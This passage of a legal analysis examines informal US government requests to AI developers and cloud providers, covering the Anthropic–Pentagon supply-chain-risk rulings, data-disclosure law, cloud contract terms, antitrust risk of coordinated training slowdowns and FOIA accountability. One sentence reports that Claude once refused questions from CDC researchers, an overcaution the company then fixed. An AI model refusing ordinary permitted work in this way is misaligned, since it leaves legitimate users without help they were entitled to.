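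The Pentagon also said that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this. The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years, granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, the under secretary who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

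Lin also relied on timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei's statement. The memo and the two posts are much stronger evidence, because in them the officials wrote down what had annoyed them.

The government usually has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked. But a customer doesn't normally forbid its other suppliers to trade with a company it is in a dispute with. Lin held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to impose such a boycott, and that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing beforehand. Anthropic lost only some lesser claims, including one that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

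Judge Lin treated the boycott in Hegseth's post as a final agency action, so an official can't always avoid judicial review by announcing an order on social media. The post's wording helped Anthropic because Hegseth had written "This decision is final" and told contractors what they could not do. A judge would have much less basis for finding a final agency action if an official had phoned a cloud company and asked for a favour.

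### The Washington ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 act separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington, where it lost two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision and that the act depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because it thought only section 3252 required a bad motive.

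Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the 2018 act's meaning in the government's favour because national security was involved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act to require malice as well.

The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Claude had once refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the majority took this as evidence that it might fail during a military operation. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's apparent objection to a possible military operation. Lin found it undisputed that,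 before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation at issue in her case.

The difference between the statutes explains only part of the split over free speech. Hegseth made both designations at the same time and over the same dispute, yet Lin found retaliation and the Washington court rejected the claim. Lin was also judging the two posts and the boycott, which looked much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own purchases does.

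| Court | What it reviewed | Latest ruling | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | Both posts and the designation under section 3252 | Mostly unlawful, 27 August | In force when the Washington court ruled. The government's appeal against the March order was on hold, and observers expected it to appeal again |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | The designation under the 2018 act | Lawful, 25 September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

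Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected in California. In Washington, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The full court had announced no decision by then. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But full courts grant few such petitions, and three cases aren't many to base a prediction on.

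For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but it can't rely on Hegseth's post to make Amazon or Google stop supplying Anthropic. Officials haven't always made this distinction clear. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that, after one of Lin's rulings against the Pentagon, Under Secretary Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He could say so because of the other designation, but a contractor who read only his post might well have thought that Lin's ruling changed nothing.

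The Washington ruling may also make companies more reluctant to refuse requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority has turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That is an exaggeration for a contractor that only refuses to drop another customer, since the government would still have to identify a risk to its own systems. But a cloud company can change or switch off many of the services it sells to the government. If that control is enough to count as a risk, whatever the company's motive, the Pentagon could allege one much more easily.

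### One request in two wordings

Suppose the official in the earlier example, who wants a cloud provider to withhold 20,000 accelerators for 30 days, works in export licensing. The official might write:

> Government testers think your customer's next model could help attackers shut down power stations. Would you consider holding back 20,000 accelerators for 30 days while they finish testing? You are free to refuse, and your answer won't affect your licences or contracts.

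Or the official might write:

> Your customer's chief executive has spent the month attacking the administration on television. We would rather your customer didn't have those 20,000 accelerators for the next 30 days. I see you have three licence applications with us, and I'd like to keep this friendly.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | A question, with a reason | A preference, politely menacing |
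| Power over the provider | Considerable | The same |
| How the provider would probably take it | As advice, perhaps nervously | As a threat |
| Consequences | Ruled out | Hinted at through the licences |
| Aim | To delay a dangerous capability | To punish criticism |

The first message is lawful persuasion, and would still be lawful persuasion if courts decided that training a model is speech. The provider may still worry about its licences, but the official has done about as much as possible in a letter to reassure it. The message would look less like lawful persuasion if the provider refused and the government denied all three licences the following week.

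The second message is unlawful coercion under the test in *NRA v. Vullo*. This is true even though chips aren't speech, because the official is using them to punish the chief executive's interviews. The developer could sue, but only if it found out about the message.

The harder case combines the two. An official mentions the power stations and the pending licences but not the interviews. This is still a threat, but it is meant to stop a dangerous model, not to punish criticism. The First Amendment probably doesn't forbid it unless a court accepts that training is speech. If the department then denied the licences, the provider's main remaining argument would be that the department had exceeded its powers, which is hard to prove.

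## What legal risks does a provider run by saying yes?

A cloud company may well break the law if it agrees to an official's polite request to hold back a customer's accelerators, because the request doesn't change the company's obligations to the customer. The official has probably broken no law by asking.

Companies that obey an order usually have some legal protection, but those that comply with an informal request have no general defence of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, a company that obeys an order issued under the Defense Production Act owes no damages for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider that hands over data because of a warrant or subpoena has a statutory defence if the customer sues.

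### Can a provider hand over a customer's records?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars a cloud provider from knowingly giving the US government information about a customer unless an exception applies. The Act has separate rules for content and records.

A provider may not give a customer's content to anyone, inside or outside government, unless an exception applies. Content is what the customer gives the provider to store or process, such as code and training data. OpenJurist's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* reproduces the rule, which also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. That probably includes a model's weights, though no court seems to have decided this.

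Records are other information about the customer, such as its name, its payment details, how many chips it rented and for how long. Oddly, the Act lets a provider give these to anyone except a government. A provider could tell a journalist how many chips a developer rents, if its contract allowed that, but it couldn't tell the Commerce Department. (The ban covers federal, state and local agencies but not foreign governments.)

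Chip-hours are probably the most useful thing an official could ask about, since a provider can use them to estimate the size of a training run. But an official who makes a friendly call to ask how much computing power a customer is using is inviting the provider to break federal law.

A provider may disclose information if the customer consents, though the official could then ask the customer directly. It may also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, for example if a customer attacks its network.

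The emergency exception applies if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosing the information without delay. A provider that finds a customer's AI agents attacking a hospital's computers could use it immediately. The exception would be much harder to use if an official said that a model six weeks from completion might be good at attacking power stations, because six weeks is long enough to get a court order. But a court might forgive a provider for believing an official who exaggerated.

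The government can compel disclosure instead, under a neighbouring section that Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* reproduces:

| Information | May the provider volunteer it to a US official? | How can the government usually compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, length and type of service | Only under an exception | Subpoena |
| Detailed usage logs | Only under an exception | Court order, based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation |
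| Code, training data and probably weights | Only under an exception | Warrant |

Training a large model isn't a crime, so an official who is merely worried about one may have no way to compel the provider to hand over its usage logs. This gives the official good reason to ask for them informally, but it also gives the provider good reason to refuse.

The Act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public. Amazon, Microsoft and Google clearly do. A developer that trains models in its own data centre doesn't, and neither does a company that only sells chips. A neocloud that rents all its capacity to two or three hand-picked tenants could argue that it doesn't serve the public, but that argument might fail.

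In 2002, the airline JetBlue gave passenger data to a military contractor after an official request. Passengers sued, and in 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover airlines, a defence that a cloud company wouldn't have.

A customer can sue over a knowing violation and recover its losses plus whatever the provider gained, with a minimum of $1,000. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful. The minimum matters little when a provider has wronged one developer, though that developer's losses could be large if a trade secret leaked. It matters much more for a company with millions of customers. AT&T and other phone companies faced dozens of customer lawsuits after they helped the National Security Agency collect communications without warrants. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity if senior officials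 had assured them in writing that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. Congress might not do the same for a provider that agrees to an informal request about a training run.

### When does a helpful provider become a government agent?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies, so a company can search files that police would need a warrant to open. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to its search. Lu (2025) applies this rule to cloud companies in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

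The Supreme Court has given no clear test, so appeals courts have developed their own:

| Federal appeals courts | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know about the search and go along with it? Did the company intend to help the government or to serve its own ends? |
| First Circuit | How far did the government instigate or control the search? Whom did the company mainly want to help? |
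| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the company perform a public function, act under government compulsion or cooperate with the government? One of the three is enough. |

Most of the recent cases concern technology companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires them to report what they find but doesn't require them to scan. Courts have mostly accepted that the companies have their own reasons for scanning. In one case, a brief statement from Facebook that it had "an independent business purpose" was enough for the court.

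A cloud provider could likewise point to its acceptable-use policy, which lets it investigate illegal or harmful activity. But Lu found no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models their customers are training. If a provider started inspecting them the day after an official called, it would have trouble claiming this was its own idea.

Lu concludes that providers will probably remain private actors if they limit themselves to known violations of their own policies, and that the risk of becoming government agents grows if they monitor customers broadly or access encrypted content. She mainly considered monitoring that a law or regulation would require. A request does not compel the provider to act, which helps the provider under the compulsion test. This helps less in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Washington State, because a company there can become a government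 agent by volunteering.

Also, the Fourth Amendment protects only information that the customer can reasonably expect to keep private. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for what they voluntarily reveal to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), for example, the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled, because he had given them to the phone company.

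Lu thinks usage logs and purchases of computing power are like dialled numbers, because providers use them in their ordinary business, but that encrypted content stays protected. She relies partly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine for location records held by phone companies. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message doesn't make it private in the constitutional sense, any more than writing it in an obscure language does. The argument on Lu's side is that encryption is more like a lock, because nobody can read the data without the key. The lock comparison seems right for a developer that keeps its own keys, but courts haven't settled the question.

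Courts are also divided on whether customers consent to searches by accepting a company's terms of service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers responsible for their own data, and none says it will monitor content for law enforcement. Lu therefore doubts that accepting their terms amounts to consent.

The Stored Communications Act protects the number of chips a customer rents, even though the Constitution probably doesn't. A provider that checked only the constitutional question would wrongly conclude that the number has no legal protection.

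The government bears most of the risk under the Fourth Amendment. A court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, which hurts prosecutors, not the provider. A company that works with state officials might face a civil-rights suit, but the Supreme Court has refused since 2001 to allow the equivalent claim against private companies acting for federal officials. Withholding chips alone is unlikely to raise these Fourth Amendment issues because it doesn't involve a search.

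### What do cloud contracts allow?

A provider that withholds capacity it has promised needs an excuse under its contract or under the general law. The general law often excuses a company that fails to perform because of a government order. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods such as chips. It excuses a seller that complies in good faith with a government "regulation or order", even an invalid one, but a request is neither.

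One precedent dates from the Vietnam War, when officials got aircraft makers to put military work first, often through informal pressure instead of the formal priority orders available under the Defense Production Act. McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines, and a jury awarded the airline nearly $25 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because the trial judge had refused to treat the informal requests as an excuse for the delays.

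A cloud company could cite that case if a defence official asked it to serve the military before other customers. The case would be less help if an official objected to a training run and the company responded by leaving chips idle or giving them to another commercial customer.

The provider's own terms may give it more room. Amazon and Google both publish standard cloud agreements, which in 2025 contained the following:

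| | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | If the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or anyone else, could be unlawful or could expose Amazon to liability, or if the customer breaks the agreement | If Google reasonably believes that the law requires it or that the customer's use could harm the service or other customers, or for certain breaches |
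| Government involvement | Amazon may end the agreement at once to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities" | No mention of requests |
| Ending the agreement without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Most the provider must pay | What the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Losses it need not cover | Include lost profits and unavailability of the service | Include lost revenue and profits |

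A mere request would therefore qualify under Amazon's termination clause. But that clause lets Amazon end the whole agreement, and it doesn't obviously let Amazon keep the customer while withholding 20,000 accelerators for a month, as the official in the earlier example wanted. Google's terms give a request no special status, and Google can hardly claim that the law requires it to comply with a request it is free to refuse.

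The information an official gives a provider may matter more than the request. If the official shows Amazon credible evidence that a customer is preparing an attack, Amazon could suspend the customer as a security risk, whether or not the official asked it to.

Amazon's terms let it drop a customer at an official's request, but they are stricter about data. According to Lu, Amazon promises to disclose customer content only if the law or a binding government order requires it, and Microsoft responds only to valid legal process.

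If the provider does break the contract, the exclusions matter more than the overall cap. A developer whose release slips by a month usually couldn't recover the lost sales. It might claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere, which would be $7.2 million if it rented the 20,000 accelerators for a month at $3 an hour each instead of $2.50. Amazon would probably reply that the developer lost this money because the service was unavailable, and that its terms exclude such losses.

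These limits might not protect a provider that broke its promise on purpose, but under California law the customer would have to show that the provider had also violated a separate legal duty. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that companies can't use a contract to limit their liability for wilful injury, but it made an exception for pure breaches of contract.

The largest developers reserve capacity years ahead and negotiate their own terms, most of which are confidential. The standard agreements are therefore a better guide to what could happen to a start-up than to what could happen to OpenAI.

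### What if several providers agree?

A provider may usually decide for itself whom to serve, even if the idea came from an official. Agreeing with competitors on whom to serve is much riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and victims can recover three times their losses.

Executives who get a request will want to know whether officials have also asked their rivals, but a plaintiff could use the answer as evidence of an agreement between the companies. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against eight film distributors. A Texas cinema chain had sent them all the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. There was no direct proof that the distributors had discussed it with each other. An official who wrote one letter to all the large cloud companies could unintentionally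 create similar evidence.

If providers agreed with each other because an official wanted them to, the official's wishes would not be a defence under antitrust law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

In the early 1930s oil was so plentiful that East Texas crude at one point sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Officials used the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 to approve programmes in which major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners. The official in charge told an industry committee that its task was "to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis". Those programmes didn't work well, and in 1935 the major companies began buying surplus gasoline under their own arrangement, without formal approval. Prices rose, and the government prosecuted the companies.

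The companies tried to show that federal officials had encouraged the buying and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that even if government employees had "winked at" the programmes or tacitly approved them, the companies would have gained no immunity (Justia). They could get immunity only through the method Congress had set, which required the president's approval. Even a formal approval would have lapsed in June 1935, when the 1933 Act expired.

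### A joint slowdown of training

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down together until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that his suggestions included limits on the computing power used for training, and warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output.

If the court saw the agreement as only a promise to produce less, it would hold it illegal without asking whether it was beneficial. If the limit was part of a genuine joint project, the court would weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight therefore thinks it much safer for companies to research safety together while each sets its own timetable.

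A safety argument may not help much even if the court does weigh the effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

Cloud companies would be in a worse position than developers if they jointly capped how many chips each customer could rent, because they sell chip time and a shortage would raise its price. Suppose a cap added 20 cents to each of 500 million chip-hours. Customers would have overpaid by $100 million. US antitrust law triples damages, so the companies could owe $300 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it.

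Someone has already sued over an alleged slowdown. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating in a way that could harm paying subscribers. The allegation may fail, since companies can publicly call for the same thing without agreeing with each other to do it. But talk of a slowdown can quickly lead to litigation.

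AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). But *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said in the same report that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. He also helps lead the White House's AI task force, so his agency might sue companies for jointly exercising restraint at the task force's request.

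Other enforcers have been more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division offered to meet with any leading AI laboratory that had a concern, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But the officials mainly draw on a 2014 statement about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, which would support an agreement between companies to warn each other about a jailbreak much better than it would support an agreement to train smaller models.

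### The statutory way to agree

The Defense Production Act gives companies a real defence if officials follow section 708, the part on voluntary agreements. Roughly, the process works like this:

1. The president, or a senior official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. A delegated official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the attorney general's approval to do so.
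3. The companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that officials normally announce a week ahead in the Federal Register. Someone keeps a verbatim transcript.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general publishes a finding that no less anticompetitive plan would reasonably do the job.
5. Officials actively supervise the agreement, which expires after five years unless they renew it.

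A company that is sued must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the scope of the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The older version of the defence was harder on companies because they had to prove their own good faith, as White & Case (2020) explain. The attorney general can end an agreement at any time, and the defence does not cover anything the companies do afterwards.

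Officials might be able to use section 708 to slow down training, depending on the purpose. Congress wrote the section to help industry produce more for defence, and its heading still mentions "expansion of production capacity and supply". An agreement to hold back chips would do the opposite. But in 2009 Congress removed similar words from the main text, which now refers only to helping provide for the national defence. Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes the Act's definition of national defence as broad enough to include preparing for national emergencies. A slowdown meant to prevent cyberattacks on power stations would have a decent chance of meeting that definition, while one meant to give safety researchers more time in general would be harder to justify.

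The Defense Production Act's process for voluntary agreements is still available. Its antitrust protection is permanent, unlike most of the Act, and the Energy Department issued its own rules for these agreements in August 2025 (eCFR, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

An approved agreement also gives a provider a defence if it breaks a customer's contract mainly because it is carrying out the agreement during an emergency. The provider must still limit the customer's losses as far as possible.

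A section 708 agreement wouldn't clearly solve the privacy problem. Participants must let officials inspect their documents about the agreement, but nothing in section 708 expressly overrides the Stored Communications Act. A cloud provider would be wise to get a developer's consent before giving officials the usage figures needed to check that the developer had slowed down.

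## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account for a request?

Anyone who wants to challenge an informal request has to show who made it, what they asked for and what the company did because of it. The official and the company usually know all of this, but often neither wants to say.

### How both sides can deny it

A request made by phone leaves no document. If it later causes trouble, the official can say he only asked a question, and the company can say it was already considering doing what he asked. Both may be telling the truth as they remember it.

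Unwritten approval is also hard to prove. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it and had received approval to deploy it. The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement three days after the release. If someone did approve the model, the public doesn't know who did or whether that person had the authority to do so. The order is much easier to attribute because Commerce Secretary Lutnick put it in a dated letter and cited the laws he was using, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

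Several offices can also share a request so that each can disown it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on one unnamed source to identify the two White House offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. The Commerce Department was also involved, as Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and CAISI examined it. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", an unnamed White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted."

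That reply is correct about the law. It doesn't settle whether officials had asked OpenAI to wait, which OpenAI had already confirmed. (BIS, the export-control agency, later distanced itself even from a binding rule, when it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.)

Companies have their own reasons to call a decision voluntary. In May, sources at leading AI developers described cooperation with the White House as a way to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A company that complains of pressure risks losing the goodwill it gained by agreeing, and it tells its customers that officials can influence its decisions. A cloud company that drops a customer usually has a stronger legal position if it cites a breach of its terms rather than a request it could have refused.

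So the official and the company may both prefer the same account of what was said. The customer has the best reason to dispute it but wasn't part of the conversation.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing a collection of about 250,000 leaked US diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its Swedish host with traffic on 28 November, and WikiLeaks moved to servers it rented through Amazon's self-service system, according to Associated Press (2010).

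On Tuesday, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee contacted Amazon "for an explanation". On Wednesday morning, Amazon told them that it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks. The committee's chairman, Joe Lieberman, announced this himself in the committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*. He called Amazon's decision right and said it should set the standard for other companies. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) noted that earlier that week he had urged the federal government to shut the site down.

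Amazon said on Thursday that reports of a government inquiry prompting its decision to drop WikiLeaks were "inaccurate", and denied that cyberattacks were the reason (Reuters, *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*). It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. It also said it was "not credible" that anyone had redacted 250,000 documents carefully enough to protect innocent people (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy*, 2010). WikiLeaks accused Amazon of cowardice and lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010).

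One weakness in Amazon's explanation is that WikiLeaks had published only a few hundred of the cables by then, so Amazon was objecting mostly to what the site might do later. Amazon also acted within about a day of hearing from the committee. But the cables dominated world news that week, and Amazon would have had to decide what to do about its new customer even if no senator had taken an interest. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the committee prompted the decision.

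A senator can't order a company to drop a customer, but a committee chairman can hold hearings and promote legislation. Econlib (2010) argued that any American manager who hears from the staff of a Senate committee with "Homeland Security" in its name knows to pay attention. That's probably right, so the staff didn't have to ask Amazon to do anything. They could have asked only for an explanation, and Amazon could have guessed what would please them.

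Human Rights First (2010) urged Amazon to disclose which parts of the government had contacted it and how it had made the decision. Tableau Software, which hosted charts about the cables, was more forthcoming than Amazon. It removed the charts at about the same time and said it was responding to Lieberman's public appeal. If Tableau had cited only its terms of service, the two removals would have looked much the same.

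### How good is the evidence?

The WikiLeaks case and two of the 2026 requests compare as follows:

| Case | Is the request confirmed? | Is its content known? | Is its effect shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Lieberman confirmed the contact, but nobody has confirmed a request to drop the site | Partly. His staff asked for an explanation | No. Amazon acted quickly but denied the connection |
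| The objection to more Mythos users, April 2026 | Yes, but only by unnamed people | Partly. The security objection is better sourced than the worry about computing power | No |
| The limit on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Yes, by OpenAI | Partly. It's unclear whether officials could veto a customer | Yes. OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request |

In each of these cases, at least one side did not confirm the request on the record. Lieberman gave his name, but Amazon denied that his staff had influenced it. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-5.6 request, but officials commented on it only anonymously. Anthropic declined to comment on Mythos to Lowenkron and Anderson.

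OpenAI's account is the most convincing evidence that a request had an effect, because the company also said it disliked the arrangement. When a company says it agreed with the officials all along, it is much harder to tell what effect the request had.

### What a formal rule has to go through

Suppose a federal agency wants cloud companies to rent no more than 20,000 AI chips to any one customer, and a statute lets it impose that limit. A regulation would have to pass several checks that the agency could avoid by phoning the companies and asking them to adopt the limit.

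The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal before it issues a binding rule, take comments from the public and respond to the significant ones. The Act exempts general statements of policy and an agency's interpretations of the law. A request binds nobody, so the agency can make it without hearing from the customers who would lose their chips.

This matters less for chip exports, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mostly exempts BIS from the ordinary comment process anyway. Controls on emerging technologies may be an exception. In their June letter about Anthropic, Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues (2026) read the 2018 act as requiring notice and comment if Commerce wanted to apply its new control on AI models generally.

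A company could also challenge the regulation in court, where it would have to show that the agency had taken final action. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency to keep more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish, and ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to get less water sued. The Court said that an action is final if it meets two conditions:

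1. It completes the agency's decision-making, so it isn't tentative or a step on the way to something else.
2. It determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

The advice about the fish met both conditions. The other agency could technically ignore it, but only at its own risk, and following it protected the agency from legal penalties for harming the fish.

A request to hold back chips "while we finish testing" probably fails the first condition. It nearly always fails the second, because it doesn't change the provider's legal rights or duties. A provider that grants the request gets no legal protection in return, which weakens any argument a customer's lawyer could make that the Fish and Wildlife Service was also only giving advice. The customer would have a better argument if the official had said that the provider would lose a licence by refusing, because the request might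 then amount to a decision about that licence.

The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a customer couldn't use the Act to challenge a request from him.

A formal act also gives a judge something to compare with the government's other conduct. When Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic in August, she pointed out that the government was using Mythos itself, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. That helped persuade her that the stated security concerns weren't sincere.

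### How a request avoids Congress and the budget office

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by simple majorities, without a filibuster in the Senate, though the president can veto the cancellation. The law also covers some guidance, and in 2018 Congress used it to cancel a consumer agency's five-year-old bulletin on car loans.

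But the law excludes rules of "particular applicability", meaning those addressed to specific parties. It would therefore not cover a request to OpenAI alone, even if that request counted as a rule, and it would not cover an is-informed letter. The same request to every large cloud company might be general enough to be covered, but Congress would have to find out about it.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is the one check written with voluntary requests in mind. An agency needs the budget office's clearance to send a questionnaire to ten or more companies, which usually involves two public comment periods, of 60 and 30 days. An official who wants to know about a training run that ends in six weeks can't wait that long.

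An official can avoid the clearance process by calling a few companies and asking each a different question. The budget office's rules also exempt a request for facts or opinions addressed to a single person, and the Act exempts intelligence activities. A request to withhold chips needs no clearance.

The remedy is also weak for voluntary requests. An agency that skips the clearance can't penalise anyone for failing to answer, but companies already face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary question.

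### Whose records can the public see?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its existing records, but it doesn't require officials to reconstruct a phone call that nobody recorded. Agencies can also withhold classified material and confidential business information, and the 2018 export act separately protects much of what companies tell BIS when they apply for licences.

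Congress extended FOIA to the Executive Office of the President, but courts have excluded the president's immediate staff and any unit whose only function is to advise and assist him. The offices that deal with AI companies therefore fall under different laws:

| Office | Does FOIA apply? | Which law governs its records? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, including BIS and CAISI | Yes | Federal Records Act |
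| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Yes | Federal Records Act |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Probably | Probably the Federal Records Act |
| National Security Council | No | Presidential Records Act |
| The president's chief of staff and personal advisers | No | Presidential Records Act |
| The vice president's office | No | Presidential Records Act |

The entry for the National Cyber Director is uncertain because the office mainly advises the president, but Congress also gave it duties of its own, such as reviewing agencies' cybersecurity budgets. No court seems to have settled the question.

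At least one of the two offices that made the GPT-5.6 request is therefore subject to FOIA. Its officials can't avoid FOIA by using private accounts. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected the Office of Science and Technology Policy's argument that its director's emails were beyond FOIA's reach because he kept them on another organisation's server. If an official there wrote to OpenAI, the message could eventually be released, unless an exemption applies.

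The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, is probably exempt from FOIA. In 1993 the same appeals court held that President Reagan's task force on deregulation wasn't an agency, although the vice president chaired it and cabinet members sat on it. FOIA probably still covers papers that members keep at their own departments.

The National Archives' rules also require agencies to create records of substantive decisions and commitments that officials reach orally. A Commerce official who gets a promise from a cloud company over the phone should write it down. If the official doesn't, outsiders generally can't sue to get the record written, and they would first need to know about the call.

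In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer to change a model, "formally or informally", and how they recorded those changes under FOIA and the Federal Records Act. The senators asked specifically about cases in which officials mentioned an export control or another penalty as the alternative to complying.

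The Presidential Records Act keeps the records of the president's own staff from the public for years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the public can't request his White House's records until January 2034. He can restrict some kinds, including confidential advice, until January 2041.

### Who is harmed but can't sue?

In the earlier example of the 20,000 accelerators, the provider agreed to the request, so it has no obvious reason to sue. Its customer loses the chips for a month and may never learn why.

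If the customer does find out, it has to show that the government caused its loss and that a court could do something about it. This is difficult when another company made the immediate decision. In *Bennett v. Spear*, the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over harm that the government causes through a "determinative or coercive effect" on someone else. The customer would therefore have to show that the official left the provider little real choice. Its most important witness would be the provider, which may have told everyone that it chose freely. (The social-media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* also failed to connect officials closely enough to the platforms' decisions.)

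The customer would also need a legal claim. It would struggle to find one against the government without a threat or a final agency action, and its contract may leave it little to recover from the provider. It has little chance of collecting damages from a federal official personally, because the Supreme Court has made constitutional claims for damages against individual officials very hard to bring.

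The customer could also run out of time, because it generally has six years to sue the federal government. A claim over a request made in late 2026 would expire in late 2032. If the only written evidence is in the White House's files, the public can't ask for it until more than a year after that. A court might extend the deadline to sue if officials had hidden the facts.

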